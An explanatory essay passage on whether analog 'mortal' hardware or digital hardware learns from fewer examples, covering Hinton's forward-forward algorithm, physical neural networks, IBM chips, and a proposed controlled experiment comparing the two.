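In a 2022 paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton calls the alternative "mortal computation". An analog device could save a great deal of energy by learning to use its own components, with all their irregularities. But its weights would then be useless in another device, and what it had learned would be lost when the device failed. To pass on its knowledge, it would have to train a new device on many examples labelled with its own answers. Even so, Hinton thinks mortal computation may be the only way to run a trillion weights on a few watts.

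Mortal hardware also makes backpropagation, the usual training method, difficult. Backpropagation calculates the slope for an early layer by multiplying the slopes of all the layers after it, which requires an accurate model of how each layer responds. If the estimated slope of each of 20 layers is 10% too high, the product is too large by a factor of 1.1²⁰, about 6.7. Overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, but some weights would still move by the wrong amount or even in the wrong direction.

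In 2022, Logan Wright, Tatsuhiro Onodera and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the physical device to produce each answer and a digital model of it only to estimate the slopes. Measuring the device's real answer each time kept the model's errors from building up. Their devices included a metal plate vibrated by a loudspeaker, which helped classify handwritten digits with 87% accuracy. The method still requires a digital computer and a reasonably good model of the device.

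Hinton's forward-forward algorithm needs no such model. It trains the network on real examples and false ones, such as a picture of a 7 labelled as a 3. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones, so no slopes have to pass back through the hardware. This suits analog hardware, but in Hinton's test on handwritten digits it took three times as many passes through the same images as backpropagation. A network trained this way got 1.36% wrong after 60 passes, and backpropagation did about as well after 20.

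The line between mortal and immortal hardware is less sharp than Hinton's terms suggest. IBM's engineers copied weights from software to analog chips and lost only some accuracy, and training with added noise makes such copies more reliable. But each copy is still approximate, and a device that relied less on its own physical quirks would save less energy by using them. Dharmendra Modha of IBM gave a similar reason for making the company's brain-inspired TrueNorth chip digital. Communications of the ACM reports that the chip's networks learned on a separate system, and that digital circuits helped guarantee the chip would behave exactly as the software did.

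Hinton makes a strong case about how much digital systems can learn in total, but copying them doesn't reduce the number of examples they need. In the mushroom example, a slow learner needed 2,000 photographs. A hundred copies could study 20 each and share the results in a hundredth of the time, but they would still need all 2,000 photographs. Copying helps most when data is plentiful and time is short, as when a fleet of cars shares what each car has encountered on the road.

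Digital hardware might also reduce the number of examples needed. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that digital computers easily perform a wider range of mathematical operations than biological networks do. One of these operations, attention, lets language models learn from examples in a prompt. It multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be awkward to do with neurons.

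### Changing only the hardware

To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers would have to give an analog device and a digital one the same task, inputs, starting weights and learning rule, then count the examples each needed to reach a set accuracy. Ambrogio and colleagues' 2018 experiment came close, but it compared final accuracy rather than the number of examples. A full test would also need many runs, equally thorough tuning of both devices' settings, and tasks not used for the tuning.

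Adding a third learner, a digital simulation of the analog device with its measured noise and irregularities, would make the result much easier to interpret. Researchers could run the simulation with different numbers of bits.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three need the same number of examples | The medium makes no difference on this task |
| The device and its simulation both need fewer than the ordinary program | The noise or irregularities help, and a digital machine can copy them |
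| The device beats its simulation, but the gap closes as the simulation uses more bits | Rounding slows learning, and enough bits solve the problem |
| The device beats its simulation by the same amount however many bits it uses | The simulation leaves out something that matters |

Only the last result would be evidence that continuous hardware has an advantage no digital machine can match. Even then, researchers would first have to check whether they had overlooked something ordinary, such as an unmeasured effect of temperature.

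The test is much harder with living neurons, because nobody knows their learning rule or what their wiring already favours. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes the nearest attempt. Zenas Chao and colleagues first trained a digital simulation of a network of spiking neurons to move a virtual animal to a target area and keep it there, using a learning rule based on spike timing. Douglas Bakkum and colleagues then used the same principles to train living cultures. The aim was to develop a training method, so the work didn't establish whether the simulation or the cultures needed fewer examples. Researchers could now compare the two on Zhou and colleagues' navigation task by fitting a simulation to each culture's recorded spikes and giving both the same pulses and the same number of steps.
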